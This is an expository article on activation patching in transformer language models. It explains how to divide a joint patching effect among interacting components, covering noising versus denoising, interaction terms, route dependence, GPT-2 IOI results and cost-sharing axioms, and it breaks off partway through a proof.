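# Dividing the effect of activation patching among interacting model components

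## Patching experiments and the problem of shared credit

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. An experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces some of its activations with those from a run on another input, and measures how the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute, and researchers apply it mostly to language models. Some call it causal tracing, interchange intervention or causal mediation analysis.

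The last of these names comes from causal inference, where the standard example is medical. A drug may cause headaches, patients may take aspirin for them, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. How much of the drug's effect, then, runs through the aspirin? In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) asked the same question about OpenAI's GPT-2 language models, asking how much of the models' tendency to continue "The nurse said that" with "she" runs through a particular neuron or attention head.

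The measured effect of patching a single part is hard to interpret as that part's contribution when parts interact. Patching two parts together may change the output by more or less than the sum of their separate effects, and then it is unclear how much of the joint effect belongs to each.

### Heads, neurons and the residual stream

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For every token position, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its position. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) describe the stream as a shared channel that each part of the model reads from and adds its output to.

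The two kinds of parts that do this are attention heads and MLP layers. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head gives a weight to that position and every earlier one (how strongly it "attends" to each) and copies over a transformed mixture of what it finds there. MLP layers work on one position at a time, and each consists of thousands of neurons, single numbers that the layer computes from the stream. At the end, the model converts the stream into one score per possible next token, called the token's logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. Here, a component is any part whose activation an experimenter can replace on its own: a head, a neuron or a whole MLP layer.

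Components add their outputs into one stream, but their effects are often not additive, because the sum then passes through non-linear steps.

### A patching experiment, step by step

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on a clean input, which produces the behaviour under study, and save the activations. For "The Eiffel Tower is in" the model should answer "Paris".
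2. Run it on a corrupted input, a matched one that does not produce the behaviour, and record the output. "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome".
3. Run it on the corrupted input again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved clean one and let the rest of the model carry on from there.

If the third run moves the output back towards "Paris", the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The experimenter then repeats the third run for every other component of interest.

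Experimenters usually measure how far the output moves back with the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", which equals the log-odds between the two answers (*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, 2023). Zhang and Nanda subtract the corrupted run's value and divide by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the logit difference because it is roughly linear in the residual stream, so a component can easily add a fixed amount to it. Probability is exponential in the logits, so the same push of +2 on a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other components have already done. An experimenter who measures probabilities may therefore find interactions created by the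 choice of scale.

The three runs above use denoising, which puts a component's clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether it suffices to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the model needs the clean one to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two methods are not symmetric. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes noising as the current default for measuring importance in transformers, though denoising remains common.

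The order of layers is one complication. Overwriting a component changes the input to every later component, and a late component's clean activation already reflects what earlier ones computed. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one later neuron, which turns the combination into "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone fully restores the answer, even though the neuron needs the head's output to compute its clean value. Denoising the head alone does nothing, because the "Peace" half of the combination is still corrupt.

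### The indirect object identification task

Much of the evidence on shared credit comes from one task in one small model, GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a ball to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Over 100,000 examples, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56.

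Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit, a set of components that they claim carries it out. The circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, which work roughly as follows in the example sentence.

- Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the position just after it, that of "went".
- Induction heads, active at the second "John", attend to that "went" and so pick up the fact that "John" has occurred before.
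- Duplicate-token heads reach the same result more directly, by attending from the second "John" to the first. Both they and the induction heads signal the duplication and where the first "John" stood.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it lowers the attention that the name movers pay to "John".
- Name movers, three heads in late layers, attend to the name that remains and copy it to the output.
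- Negative name movers, two heads, do the same with the opposite sign and so push the answer down. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging limits the cost of confident mistakes.
- Backup name movers, eight heads, mostly stay out of the way until an experimenter knocks out the regular name movers, whereupon they take over the job.

Two kinds of interaction make credit hard to divide, and the circuit contains both. Name movers and their backups can substitute for one another, while name movers and S-inhibition heads depend on one another. Name movers need the signal from the S-inhibition heads to avoid copying the wrong name, and that signal is useless unless some head copies a name.

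The results of patching here also depend on the corrupted prompt. Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", so that "John" became the right answer, and denoising with the logit difference identified only one of the three name movers. When they changed the first "John" and the indirect object instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all heads of GPT-2 small by noising and by denoising. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but only 0.51 when it replaced them with three unrelated names. A patching effect is therefore specific to a component, a pair of inputs and a direction of patching.

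### Effects of whole sets

Let N be the set of components under study and S any subset of N. Let v(S) be the change in output, relative to the corrupted run, when the components in S have their clean values and the rest of N have their corrupted ones. Then v(∅) = 0, and v(N) is the joint effect of the whole set. Denoising a single component i measures v({i}), while noising it measures v(N) − v(N \ {i}), the loss from corrupting i while the rest of N stays clean.

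Other papers use similar definitions. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines the effect of overwriting a set of components at once, starting from the clean run. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) treats ten IOI heads as players in a cooperative game and gives every coalition a value.

The definition of v(S) holds components outside S at their corrupted values. Ordinary patching does not hold them fixed, so those in later layers recompute their outputs from a partly clean residual stream. The two procedures agree for heads in the same layer, which cannot read one another's output, but they can give different results for components in different layers, as in the Nobel example.

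The function F(x) extends v to partial patches. For each component i, the number x_i measures how far its activation has moved in a straight line from the corrupted value (x_i = 0) to the clean one (x_i = 1), and F(x) is the resulting change in output. F(x) equals v(S) when x_i is 1 for the components in S and 0 for the others. F contains more information than v, since two functions can agree whenever every component is fully clean or fully corrupted and still differ for partial patches.

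### Two toy cases

Two heads in the same layer can interact in different ways when patched. Let F be the normalised output, and let xᵢ be 0 when head i is unpatched and 1 when it is patched. If F = min(1, x₁ + x₂), patching either head alone restores the behaviour, and patching the second adds nothing. If F = x₁x₂, the output stays at zero unless both heads are patched.

| | F = min(1, x₁ + x₂) | F = x₁x₂ |
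|---|---|---|
| v({1}), v({2}) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| v({1, 2}), the joint effect | 1 | 1 |
| Denoising one head at a time | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Noising one head at a time | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

For the noising row, both heads start clean, so the output is 1 in either case. Corrupting one head gives min(1, 0 + 1) = 1 in the first case, a loss of 0, and 0 × 1 = 0 in the second, a loss of 1. The one-at-a-time effects therefore sum to 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, although the joint effect is 1 in both. Switching the direction of patching only swaps the two errors.

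Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point by comparing the first case to an OR gate and the second to an AND gate. They suggest that in real transformers, redundant heads working in parallel produce the OR pattern, and heads that depend on earlier heads produce the AND pattern. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) add a third gate, the ADDER, which sums its inputs. They argue that noising recovers AND and ADDER gates in full but misses part of an OR gate, while denoising misses part of an AND gate. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined backup paths for one function, while AND gates joined paths for different functions that the model needed together.

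How far real components depart from simple addition varies a lot. Vig and colleagues found that the separate effects of GPT-2's attention heads on gender bias summed to within 0.7% to 11.3% of the joint effect. For neurons in GPT-2 small the sum was 4.0 and the joint effect 112.3, which looks like an extreme AND. Part of this may be an artefact, however. Their output measure was a ratio of two probabilities, and ratios multiply where logits add. Many small logit effects that added up perfectly to 4.7 would raise such a ratio about 113-fold, a joint effect of 112, while the separate effects summed to roughly 4.7. (Vig and colleagues averaged over many sentences, so this arithmetic is only indicative.)

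The choice of scale probably doesn't explain all of the interaction between components. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda patched windows of three, five and ten neighbouring MLP layers together and found peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the summed single-layer effects. They measured these effects in probability, but joint patching typically exceeded the sum by at least 20% across their combinations of metrics, corruptions and window sizes. In the IOI circuit, *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* reports that name-mover heads 9.9 and 10.0 (numbered by layer, then head) show almost no effect when patched one at a time but contribute substantially in pairs.

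### What the shares are for

Reporting v(S) for every set of components would avoid dividing the effect, but for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small it would take 2¹⁴⁴ measurements, about 2 × 10⁴³, and nobody could read the result. A list with one number per component is short enough to read, and researchers use such lists for at least three purposes.

The most common approach is to rank components by their individual effects. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) describes patching every head and MLP layer in two models with about 4 billion parameters each, to see which ones affect the choice between two software tools. Attention heads accounted for 80–88% of the summed effects, and the middle third of layers for 33–37%. These are percentages of the sum of one-at-a-time effects, not shares of the behaviour. In the first toy case, denoising would give each head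 50% of a total of 2, which is twice the actual effect. In the second, the total would be zero, so the percentages would be undefined.

Researchers then use rankings to select circuits. For instance, Li and Subramani score all components on each input and keep the top 1% to 30% as that input's circuit. A component that scores zero can therefore be left out of the analysis. In the first toy case, noising gives both heads a zero, even though the behaviour fails when both are missing.

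Finally, researchers want to state how much of a behaviour they have explained. Wang and colleagues report that their 26 heads reach 87% of the full model's logit difference when all other heads are knocked out. This is a joint effect, so it does not need to be divided. A claim that the name movers supply some fraction of that 87% does require dividing it, and more experiments may not show how. In the toy cases, the table already gives the effect of every possible set of heads. Equal shares would seem natural in both cases because the two heads are interchangeable, but they would not show that one head is enough in the first case while both are needed in the second.

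## When a component's share is unambiguous

Suppose an experimenter patches two components one after the other, starting from the corrupted run, and credits each with the change in output at its own step. The two credits sum to the joint effect in either order. Component 1 gets v({1}) − v(∅) if it comes first and v({1, 2}) − v({2}) if it comes second. Subtracting the former from the latter gives the interaction term of the pair:

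v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

(By definition v(∅) is zero here, but the formula also works for raw outputs, which need not start at zero.)

The formula is symmetric in the two components, so component 2's credit changes by the same amount as component 1's when it moves from first place to second. If the interaction term is zero, the order makes no difference and each component has only one possible share. Otherwise, whichever component comes second gets the whole interaction term. In the toy case min(1, x₁ + x₂), the term is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so redundant heads lose credit by coming second. In the toy case x₁x₂, it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, so heads that have an effect only together gain credit by coming second.

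### Interaction terms for larger sets

Two components may interact only when a third is clean, so with more than two components every subset S needs a term of its own:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

Here |S| is the number of components in S, also called the order of the term. For a pair, the sum reduces to the formula above, as *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) works out. For three components it is

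m({1, 2, 3}) = v({1, 2, 3}) − v({1, 2}) − v({1, 3}) − v({2, 3}) + v({1}) + v({2}) + v({3}) − v(∅).

Mathematicians call m the Möbius transform of v, and game theorists call its values Harsanyi dividends. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, describes a dividend as the part of the value that a set creates jointly and none of its proper subsets creates. Adding up the terms of all the subsets of S gives back v(S):

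v(S) = Σ m(T), summed over all subsets T of S

Every v has exactly one expansion of this kind because, as *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* (2026) explains, the functions that equal 1 when all members of a set T are present and 0 otherwise form a basis for all such v. Each of these functions is the product of the 0-or-1 variables xᵢ for the members of T, so the expansion writes v as a polynomial. For example, x₁x₂ has one non-zero term, and min(1, x₁ + x₂) becomes x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂.

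A term for three components is easier to understand as the interaction of any two of them when the third is clean, minus their interaction when the third is corrupted. This follows from a recursive property given in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023).

Testing pairs is not enough to rule out interaction. If a behaviour needs three heads at once, v is x₁x₂x₃, and the only non-zero term is the triple term. An experimenter who patches every head and every pair will see no effect. If instead any one of the three heads suffices, the three single terms are 1, the three pair terms are −1 and the triple term is +1, which sum to the joint effect of 1.

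### When the order of patching does not matter

A component adds the same effect in every patching order if and only if every interaction term that includes it and at least one other component is zero.

To prove this, suppose the components in T are already clean when the experimenter patches component i. The expansion of v(T ∪ {i}) contains all the terms of v(T), plus the terms for sets that include i. Subtracting leaves

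v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) = m({i}) + Σ m(R ∪ {i}), summed over the non-empty subsets R of T.

If all the terms in the sum are zero, the added effect is m({i}) for every T, which equals v({i}) − v(∅). Conversely, suppose some of these terms are not zero, and let R be a smallest non-empty set for which m(R ∪ {i}) ≠ 0. If the experimenter patches exactly the components in R before i, the added effect of i is m({i}) + m(R ∪ {i}), because the terms for smaller non-empty sets are zero. If i comes first, its added effect is m({i}). These two values differ, so the added effect of i depends on the order.

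Applying this result to every component shows that all shares are unambiguous exactly when all terms of order two and above are zero. Then v(S) is v(∅) plus the separate effects of the components in S, and patching one component at a time gives the right shares in either direction. A single component can also have an unambiguous share when others do not. If v = x₁x₂ + x₃, component 3 adds 1 whatever the patching order, and only the shares of components 1 and 2 are ambiguous.

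If any interaction term is non-zero, no set of shares that sums to the joint effect can match the effect each component adds in every patching order. A method can still give each component one number, for instance by averaging over all orders, as Shapley values do. But weighting all orders equally is a choice that no patching experiment can confirm or refute.

### Partial patches and routes

An experimenter can also move the components gradually and together. Let x travel along some route from all zeros (corrupted) to all ones (clean). At each small step the output changes by the sum of ∂F/∂xᵢ · dxᵢ over the components, so it is natural to credit component i with the integral of its own part:

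share of i = ∫ (∂F/∂xᵢ) dxᵢ along the route

The shares sum to the joint effect along any smooth route, by the chain rule. Patching components one at a time is the special case where the route follows the edges of the cube.

For the interaction x₁x₂, each component's share depends on the route. Suppose the route is x₂ = x₁ᵖ for some p > 0. Component 1's share is then the integral of x₁ᵖ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(p + 1). Moving both components at the same pace (p = 1) gives each a half, while p = 2 gives component 1 a third and component 2 two thirds. Other values of p can give component 1 any share strictly between 0 and 1, and the division is complete for every p.

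Cheng (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking*, proves exactly when this freedom disappears. Cheng's factors are the inputs to a ranking score, but the theorem applies to any F with continuous second derivatives on a region where each xᵢ ranges over its own open interval. Three statements are then equivalent:

1. Every component's share depends only on where the route starts and ends.
2. Every mixed partial derivative ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ with i ≠ j is zero throughout the region.
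3. F is a sum of one-variable functions, F(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

The mixed partial derivative measures how much the slope in xᵢ changes as xⱼ moves. Cheng's proof uses Stokes' theorem, but more elementary steps are enough.

Statement 2 implies statement 3. If the mixed partials are zero, the slope of F in xᵢ depends only on xᵢ. Integrating each slope gives a function fᵢ(xᵢ), and F minus the sum of these functions has zero slope in every direction, so it is constant. Statement 3 implies statement 1. If F is a sum of functions fᵢ(xᵢ) plus a constant, component i's share is the integral of fᵢ′(xᵢ), which is fᵢ at the end of the route minus fᵢ at the start, however the other components change along the way.

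To show that statement 1 implies statement 2, we can move from the lowest corner to the highest corner of a small rectangle in which only xᵢ and xⱼ vary. Component i gets one credit if it moves before j and another if it moves after. The difference between these credits is the interaction term for the four corners, which equals the integral of the mixed partial over the rectangle. If the mixed partial were nonzero at some point, it would keep its sign on a small enough rectangle around that point, and the two credits would differ. So if the route never matters, the mixed partial is zero everywhere.

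When components interact, every complete division of the effect depends on the route. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (Ward, Kamkar and Budzik, 2020) shows by how much in the simplest case, where the interaction between two components is a constant times x₁x₂. Changing the route shifts credit between them by that constant times the area between the two routes. For x₁x₂ itself, the two edge routes enclose a square of area 1, so switching from one to the other moves the whole joint effect of 1 between the components.

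A component's share is unambiguous when the effect of changing that component doesn't depend on the values of the others. The function can still be nonlinear: in x₁² + x₂³, each component has a share of exactly 1 on every route from corrupted to clean.

The condition on F is also stricter than the condition on v. For example, when F = x₁ + x₂ + x₁(1 − x₁)x₂, the last term vanishes whenever x₁ is 0 or 1, so ordinary patching shows no interaction, and each component adds 1 whichever is patched first. However, integrating the gradient along the straight line from corrupted to clean gives component 1 a share of 5/6 and component 2 a share of 7/6. Methods that use partial patches can therefore disagree with ordinary patching even when every combination of full patches has been tested.

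### Bricklayers, mortar and forces

The same condition arose when geneticists tried to divide a trait between genes and environment. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, compares two ways of building a wall. If two men lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks makes no sense. Lewontin concludes that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible" to assign a quantity to each cause of a single event.

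He makes an exception for additivity, where the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment. For two causes with two values each, this means the interaction term is zero. When additivity fails, he thinks biologists should study the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for each combination of genotype and environment. In patching, v is the corresponding table.

*Apportioning causal responsibility*, a 1988 paper by Sober (2010), starts with a case in which we can say which cause contributes more. A particle accelerates under both gravity and electricity. Newton's law gives the gravitational force, and Coulomb's law gives the electrical force. These forces add, so neither contribution depends on whether the other is present. The outputs of transformer components also add in the residual stream, but one component's effect on the logits can depend on the others.

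Averaging patching effects over many prompts does not remove the interaction between components, since the average interaction term is usually not zero. The averages also depend on which prompts are included, and a similar problem arises in biology. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, notes that biologists widely accept that neither genes nor environment deserves particular credit in a single case, though one of them may still account for more of the variation in a population. Lewontin objected that how much of the variation each accounts for depends on which genotypes and environments the population contains.

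### One head against the rest of the model

Nobody can measure v for every set of heads in GPT-2 small, but a cruder version of the test needs only four runs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues split the model into one component M and its bypass B. For a head, the bypass is the residual stream from earlier layers plus the output of the other heads in the same layer. M and B together make up the stream that feeds into later layers, which recompute their outputs in every run.

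They take their vocabulary from epidemiology:

- The pure indirect effect, PIE = v({M}) − v(∅), is the effect of making M clean while the bypass stays corrupted. Denoising measures it.
- The natural indirect effect, NIE = v({M, B}) − v({B}), is the loss from corrupting M while the bypass stays clean. Noising measures it.
- The mediated interaction, INT = v({M, B}) − v({M}) − v({B}) + v(∅), is the interaction term of M and its bypass.

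It follows that NIE = PIE + INT. (Some authors use "natural indirect effect" for what is here called the PIE.) Denoising puts M first in the order and assigns the interaction to the rest of the model, while noising puts M last and assigns it the whole interaction. Users can adopt one of these orders without noticing, through a software default. For example, *reward-lens* (2026), an interpretability library for reward models, uses noising by default.

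The interaction can be the entire effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells an example by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the direct effect and the pure indirect effect are both zero even though the patient recovers.

For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues averaged these quantities over 1,000 prompt pairs, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names (the pABC corruption). The table gives some of their results in units of logit difference. Its last column adds half of INT to PIE, which equals the average of the two patching effects.

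| Head | Role | Denoising (PIE) | Noising (NIE) | INT | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 | 1.43 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 | 0.31 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 | 0.60 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 | 0.55 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 | −1.43 |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 | −0.828 | 0.021 | −0.84 |

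Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads but ranks only 12th by noising. Putting its clean output into a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, while removing that output from a clean run lowers it by only 0.294, because the rest of the model makes up for most of the loss. An even split gives the head about 1.43, but the four runs support that number no better than they support 0.5 or 2.

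Even the sign of head 9.6's share depends on the convention for splitting its INT. The head ranks second by denoising and 142nd by noising, where the model does slightly better without it. Patching heads 8.6 and 5.5 has almost no effect in a corrupted run but a large effect in a clean run. These heads detect and pass on the repeated name, and the pABC prompt has no repeated name for the other heads to act on. Head 11.10's share is nearly unambiguous, since any split of its INT puts the share between −0.85 and −0.83.

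However, a small INT does not rule out large interactions between M and other components. If we split the bypass into its separate components and hold all of them fixed when patching, INT is the sum of every interaction term of order two and above that contains M, and these terms can cancel. For example, with F = x₁(x₂ − x₃), component 1 has no effect when the other two are both corrupted or both clean, so its PIE, NIE and INT are all zero. But it adds 1 when component 2 is clean and component 3 is corrupted, and subtracts 1 when those states are swapped.

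Something similar happens in GPT-2 small. Backup name mover 11.2 has a denoising effect of −0.361 and a noising effect of −0.359, but knocking out the three name movers changes its noising effect to +0.24. A head's share is always ambiguous when its INT is non-zero, but it can also be ambiguous when its INT is zero, because a zero INT only means that the head has the same effect when patched first as when patched last.

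### What makes the interaction large

The size of INT depends on how far the two prompts push the activations apart. Let δ_M be the change in M's output between the corrupted and the clean run, δ_B the change in the bypass, and Ψ(z) the output as a function of the residual stream z. Starting from the corrupted stream z′, define g(s, t) = Ψ(z′ + sδ_M + tδ_B). The four runs are the corners of this surface, where s and t are each 0 or 1, and INT is the integral of ∂²g/∂s∂t over the square between them. Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive from this

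INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B and |INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖.

H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four runs. The maximum is the strongest curvature anywhere in that parallelogram. The formula requires Ψ to have continuous second derivatives, which has been shown to hold for the usual smooth operations in transformers, such as softmax, GELU and layer normalisation. INT is zero if the change of prompt leaves either the component or its bypass unaffected, or if the effects of changing the two add.

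The bound also explains why INT matters less for similar prompts. Halving both changes roughly halves a head's own effect but cuts the bound on the interaction to a quarter or less, so as the prompts get closer, the interaction shrinks faster than the effect it distorts. For six IOI heads, Vaidvanathan and colleagues gradually moved only the head's activation from its clean to its corrupted value. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as the formula would suggest.

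They also compared the noising and denoising rankings on tasks other than IOI. For GPT-2 small, the rank correlations (1 means identical rankings) were as follows.

| Task | Change in the corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word switches between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | The names swap places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | One word changes the gender | 0.603 |
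| Greater-Than | The last two digits of a year become 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names (pABC) | 0.509 |

In the Greater-Than task, the model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. The correlations fell further in larger models, to 0.15 for IOI with the pABC corruption in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL.

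Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the two prompts are in meaning. That fits the two IOI rows well but predicts the other results less well. Greater-Than changes only two digits and has about the same correlation as replacing every name, while subject-verb agreement and gender bias both change a single word and have widely different correlations. The bound concerns distances between activations, and the number of changed words may be a poor measure of those distances.

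Large gaps between noising and denoising effects also appear in other tasks. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that when patching was applied to 71 prompt pairs, layer 24's attention had the largest effect in both directions. Its noising effect was about 0.56 on a normalised scale, much higher than its denoising effect.

### Compiled benchmarks and the corrupted prompt

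Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on models whose true circuit they know. Some of these models come from Tracr, a compiler that turns short human-written programs into transformer weights. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined all 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench benchmark. In 99 of them, the absolute value of INT was below 0.00001 for every component and input pair. In the other 30, INT was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

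The Tracr compiler stores each program variable in its own directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Interaction can arise only when an operation combines a component's output with something else that the corruption changes, for instance by comparing two counts. In most of these programs, noising, denoising and any average of the two therefore give a component the same score. A method that handles interaction badly can do as well on them as one that handles it properly, so success on them is weak evidence that a method will work on language models, where the noising and denoising rankings may barely correlate.

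Choosing a corrupted prompt close to the clean one can make shares less ambiguous, but it also changes what the experiment can detect. When the names in the IOI prompt swap places, INT nearly disappears, but noising ranks none of the four induction heads in the top 26. With the pABC prompt, noising ranks induction head 5.5 second. This is probably because the swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so heads that detect repetition behave much the same in the clean and corrupted runs. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, remarks that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". It uses one kind of corrupted prompt that changes the correct option's symbol and another that changes its content.

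Prompts that differ only slightly are a good choice for a narrow question, such as which heads carry the number of the subject. But finding that heads contribute additively on such prompts is no evidence that they do so when the prompts differ more. Lewontin objected to a similar inference in genetics, where researchers found little interaction within a narrow range of environments and concluded that they could assume additivity in general. Two genotypes may respond almost identically at the temperatures a population usually encounters but very differently at other temperatures.

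## Rules for dividing a joint cost, and which of them conflict

Economists face the problem of shared credit when several users incur a joint cost. If two towns build one reservoir together for less than two separate ones would cost, nobody can measure how much of the cost each town caused. Economists therefore write down rules, called axioms, that a reasonable division should obey, and prove which methods obey them. Moulin (2002), in *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing*, traces this approach to a 1953 paper by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley.

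In a cost-sharing problem, each of n agents demands an amount dᵢ of some good. A cost function C gives the cost of supplying any combination of amounts x = (x₁, …, xₙ). The cost is zero when nothing is supplied, and it never falls when an amount increases. A cost-sharing method uses the demands and the whole function C, including the costs of amounts that nobody demanded, to assign each agent a share yᵢ.

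*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) extends the problem to changes of any kind. In its example, a firm buys a good abroad, and its spending is the amount bought times the foreign price times the exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the slope of spending at the final values gives 18 for the amount, 82.5 for the price and 30 for the exchange rate. These add up to 130.5, about 50% more than the actual rise, so slopes at a single point can't divide the rise.

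### From costs to activations

To apply the theory to patching, we treat each component as an agent. Its demand dᵢ is the size of the change in its activation, with zero demand corresponding to the corrupted activation, and the cost is the joint effect F(d). Earlier, xᵢ was the fraction of the way component i had moved. To compare changes of different sizes, we now let xᵢ be the distance moved in some unit, from 0 to dᵢ. For a neuron, this can be the change in its activation, and for a head, whose output is a vector, the length of the change.

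Some assumptions of cost sharing, such as that costs never fall as demand rises, do not carry over to activation patching. A model's output can fall as components are added, as when the negative name movers in the IOI circuit lower the logit difference. A sensible method must therefore allow negative shares, which would make no sense when dividing a bill.

Corrupted activations are also not zero. Sun and Sundararajan reject the workaround of dividing the output twice, from zero to the clean activations and from zero to the corrupted ones, and subtracting the results, because it depends on how the function behaves near zero rather than between the clean and corrupted states. A component that has no effect anywhere between its corrupted and clean values could still receive credit.

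Finally, many of the rules began as principles of fairness, but components can't be treated unfairly, so a rule is worth using in patching only if it makes the shares more informative. Economists disagree about the fairness principles themselves. Moulin and Vohra (2003), in *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*, contrast two of them. Under one, agents should not pay for costs they are not responsible for, which is why international mail costs more than domestic mail. Under the other, equal demands should cost the same, which is why a letter to a remote farm needs the same stamp as a letter across town. The choice is easier for components, because equal credit for equal changes in activation would give credit to a head that has no effect on the output.

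### Completeness, additivity, dummy and symmetry

Write yᵢ(F) for component i's share when the changes d are fixed. Four rules appear in most of the literature:

- Completeness: y₁(F) + … + yₙ(F) = F(d).
- Additivity: yᵢ(F + G) = yᵢ(F) + yᵢ(G) for any two output functions F and G.
- Dummy: if changing xᵢ never changes F, whatever the values of the other components, then yᵢ(F) = 0.
- Symmetry: if swapping the values of xᵢ and xⱼ never changes F, and dᵢ = dⱼ, then yᵢ(F) = yⱼ(F).

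Only with completeness can a researcher say that the name movers supply some percentage of a behaviour.

Additivity is useful because researchers usually average the logit difference over many prompts. With an additive method, a head's share of the average effect is the average of its shares on the individual prompts. Additivity also rules out an obvious fix for one-at-a-time patching, rescaling the separate effects so that they sum to the joint effect. Suppose F = x₁ + x₂ and G = x₁ + x₁x₂, and patching changes each input from 0 to 1. The separate effects are 1 and 1 for F, and 1 and 0 for G, and both joint effects are 2. Rescaling gives shares of (1, 1) for F and (2, 0) for G, a total of (3, 1). But for F + G, the separate effects are 2 and 1 and the joint effect is 4, so rescaling gives (8/3, 4/3) instead of (3, 1).

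The dummy axiom applies only to components that have no effect whatever the state of the others. A head with no noising effect on its own is not a dummy if it matters once another head is corrupted, as backup name movers do. The axiom excludes methods that ignore how F depends on each component, such as dividing the effect in fixed proportions or in proportion to the changes dᵢ, even though both are complete and additive. Moulin and Vohra also prove that, for additive methods, the axiom is equivalent to an apparently weaker one, that if all agents but one are dummies, the remaining agent is assigned the entire cost.

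Symmetry applies only to components that are interchangeable in every state. It gives equal shares to the two heads in each of the earlier toy cases, but it does not apply to a name mover and an S-inhibition head, which do different jobs.

Path independence does not belong on this list of rules for methods, because it depends on F and no choice of method can bring it about. Economists who study the division of a surplus use the same name for an unrelated axiom, which applies when partners with different stakes divide a profit that arrives in instalments. If each partner's share of an instalment is added to their stake before the next instalment is divided, the totals must be the same as if the whole profit were divided at once. Proportional division always satisfies this axiom. For example, with stakes of 1 and 3, it divides a profit of 4 into 1 and 3. If the profit arrives in two halves,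 it splits each half into 0.5 and 1.5, and the totals are again 1 and 3.

### Why additivity and dummy lead back to routes

A representation theorem for cost sharing shows that a complete method with non-negative shares satisfies additivity and dummy exactly when it is a weighted average of path methods, which assign credit using the routes introduced in the previous section. The weights may depend on the demands but must be the same for every cost function.

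Moulin and Vohra prove a version for demands in whole units, where the possible combinations of amounts form a grid. For demands of 1 and 2 units, the grid has six points. Three paths lead from (0, 0) to (1, 2) in steps of one unit, because agent 1's only unit can come before, between or after agent 2's two units. The proof goes roughly as follows.

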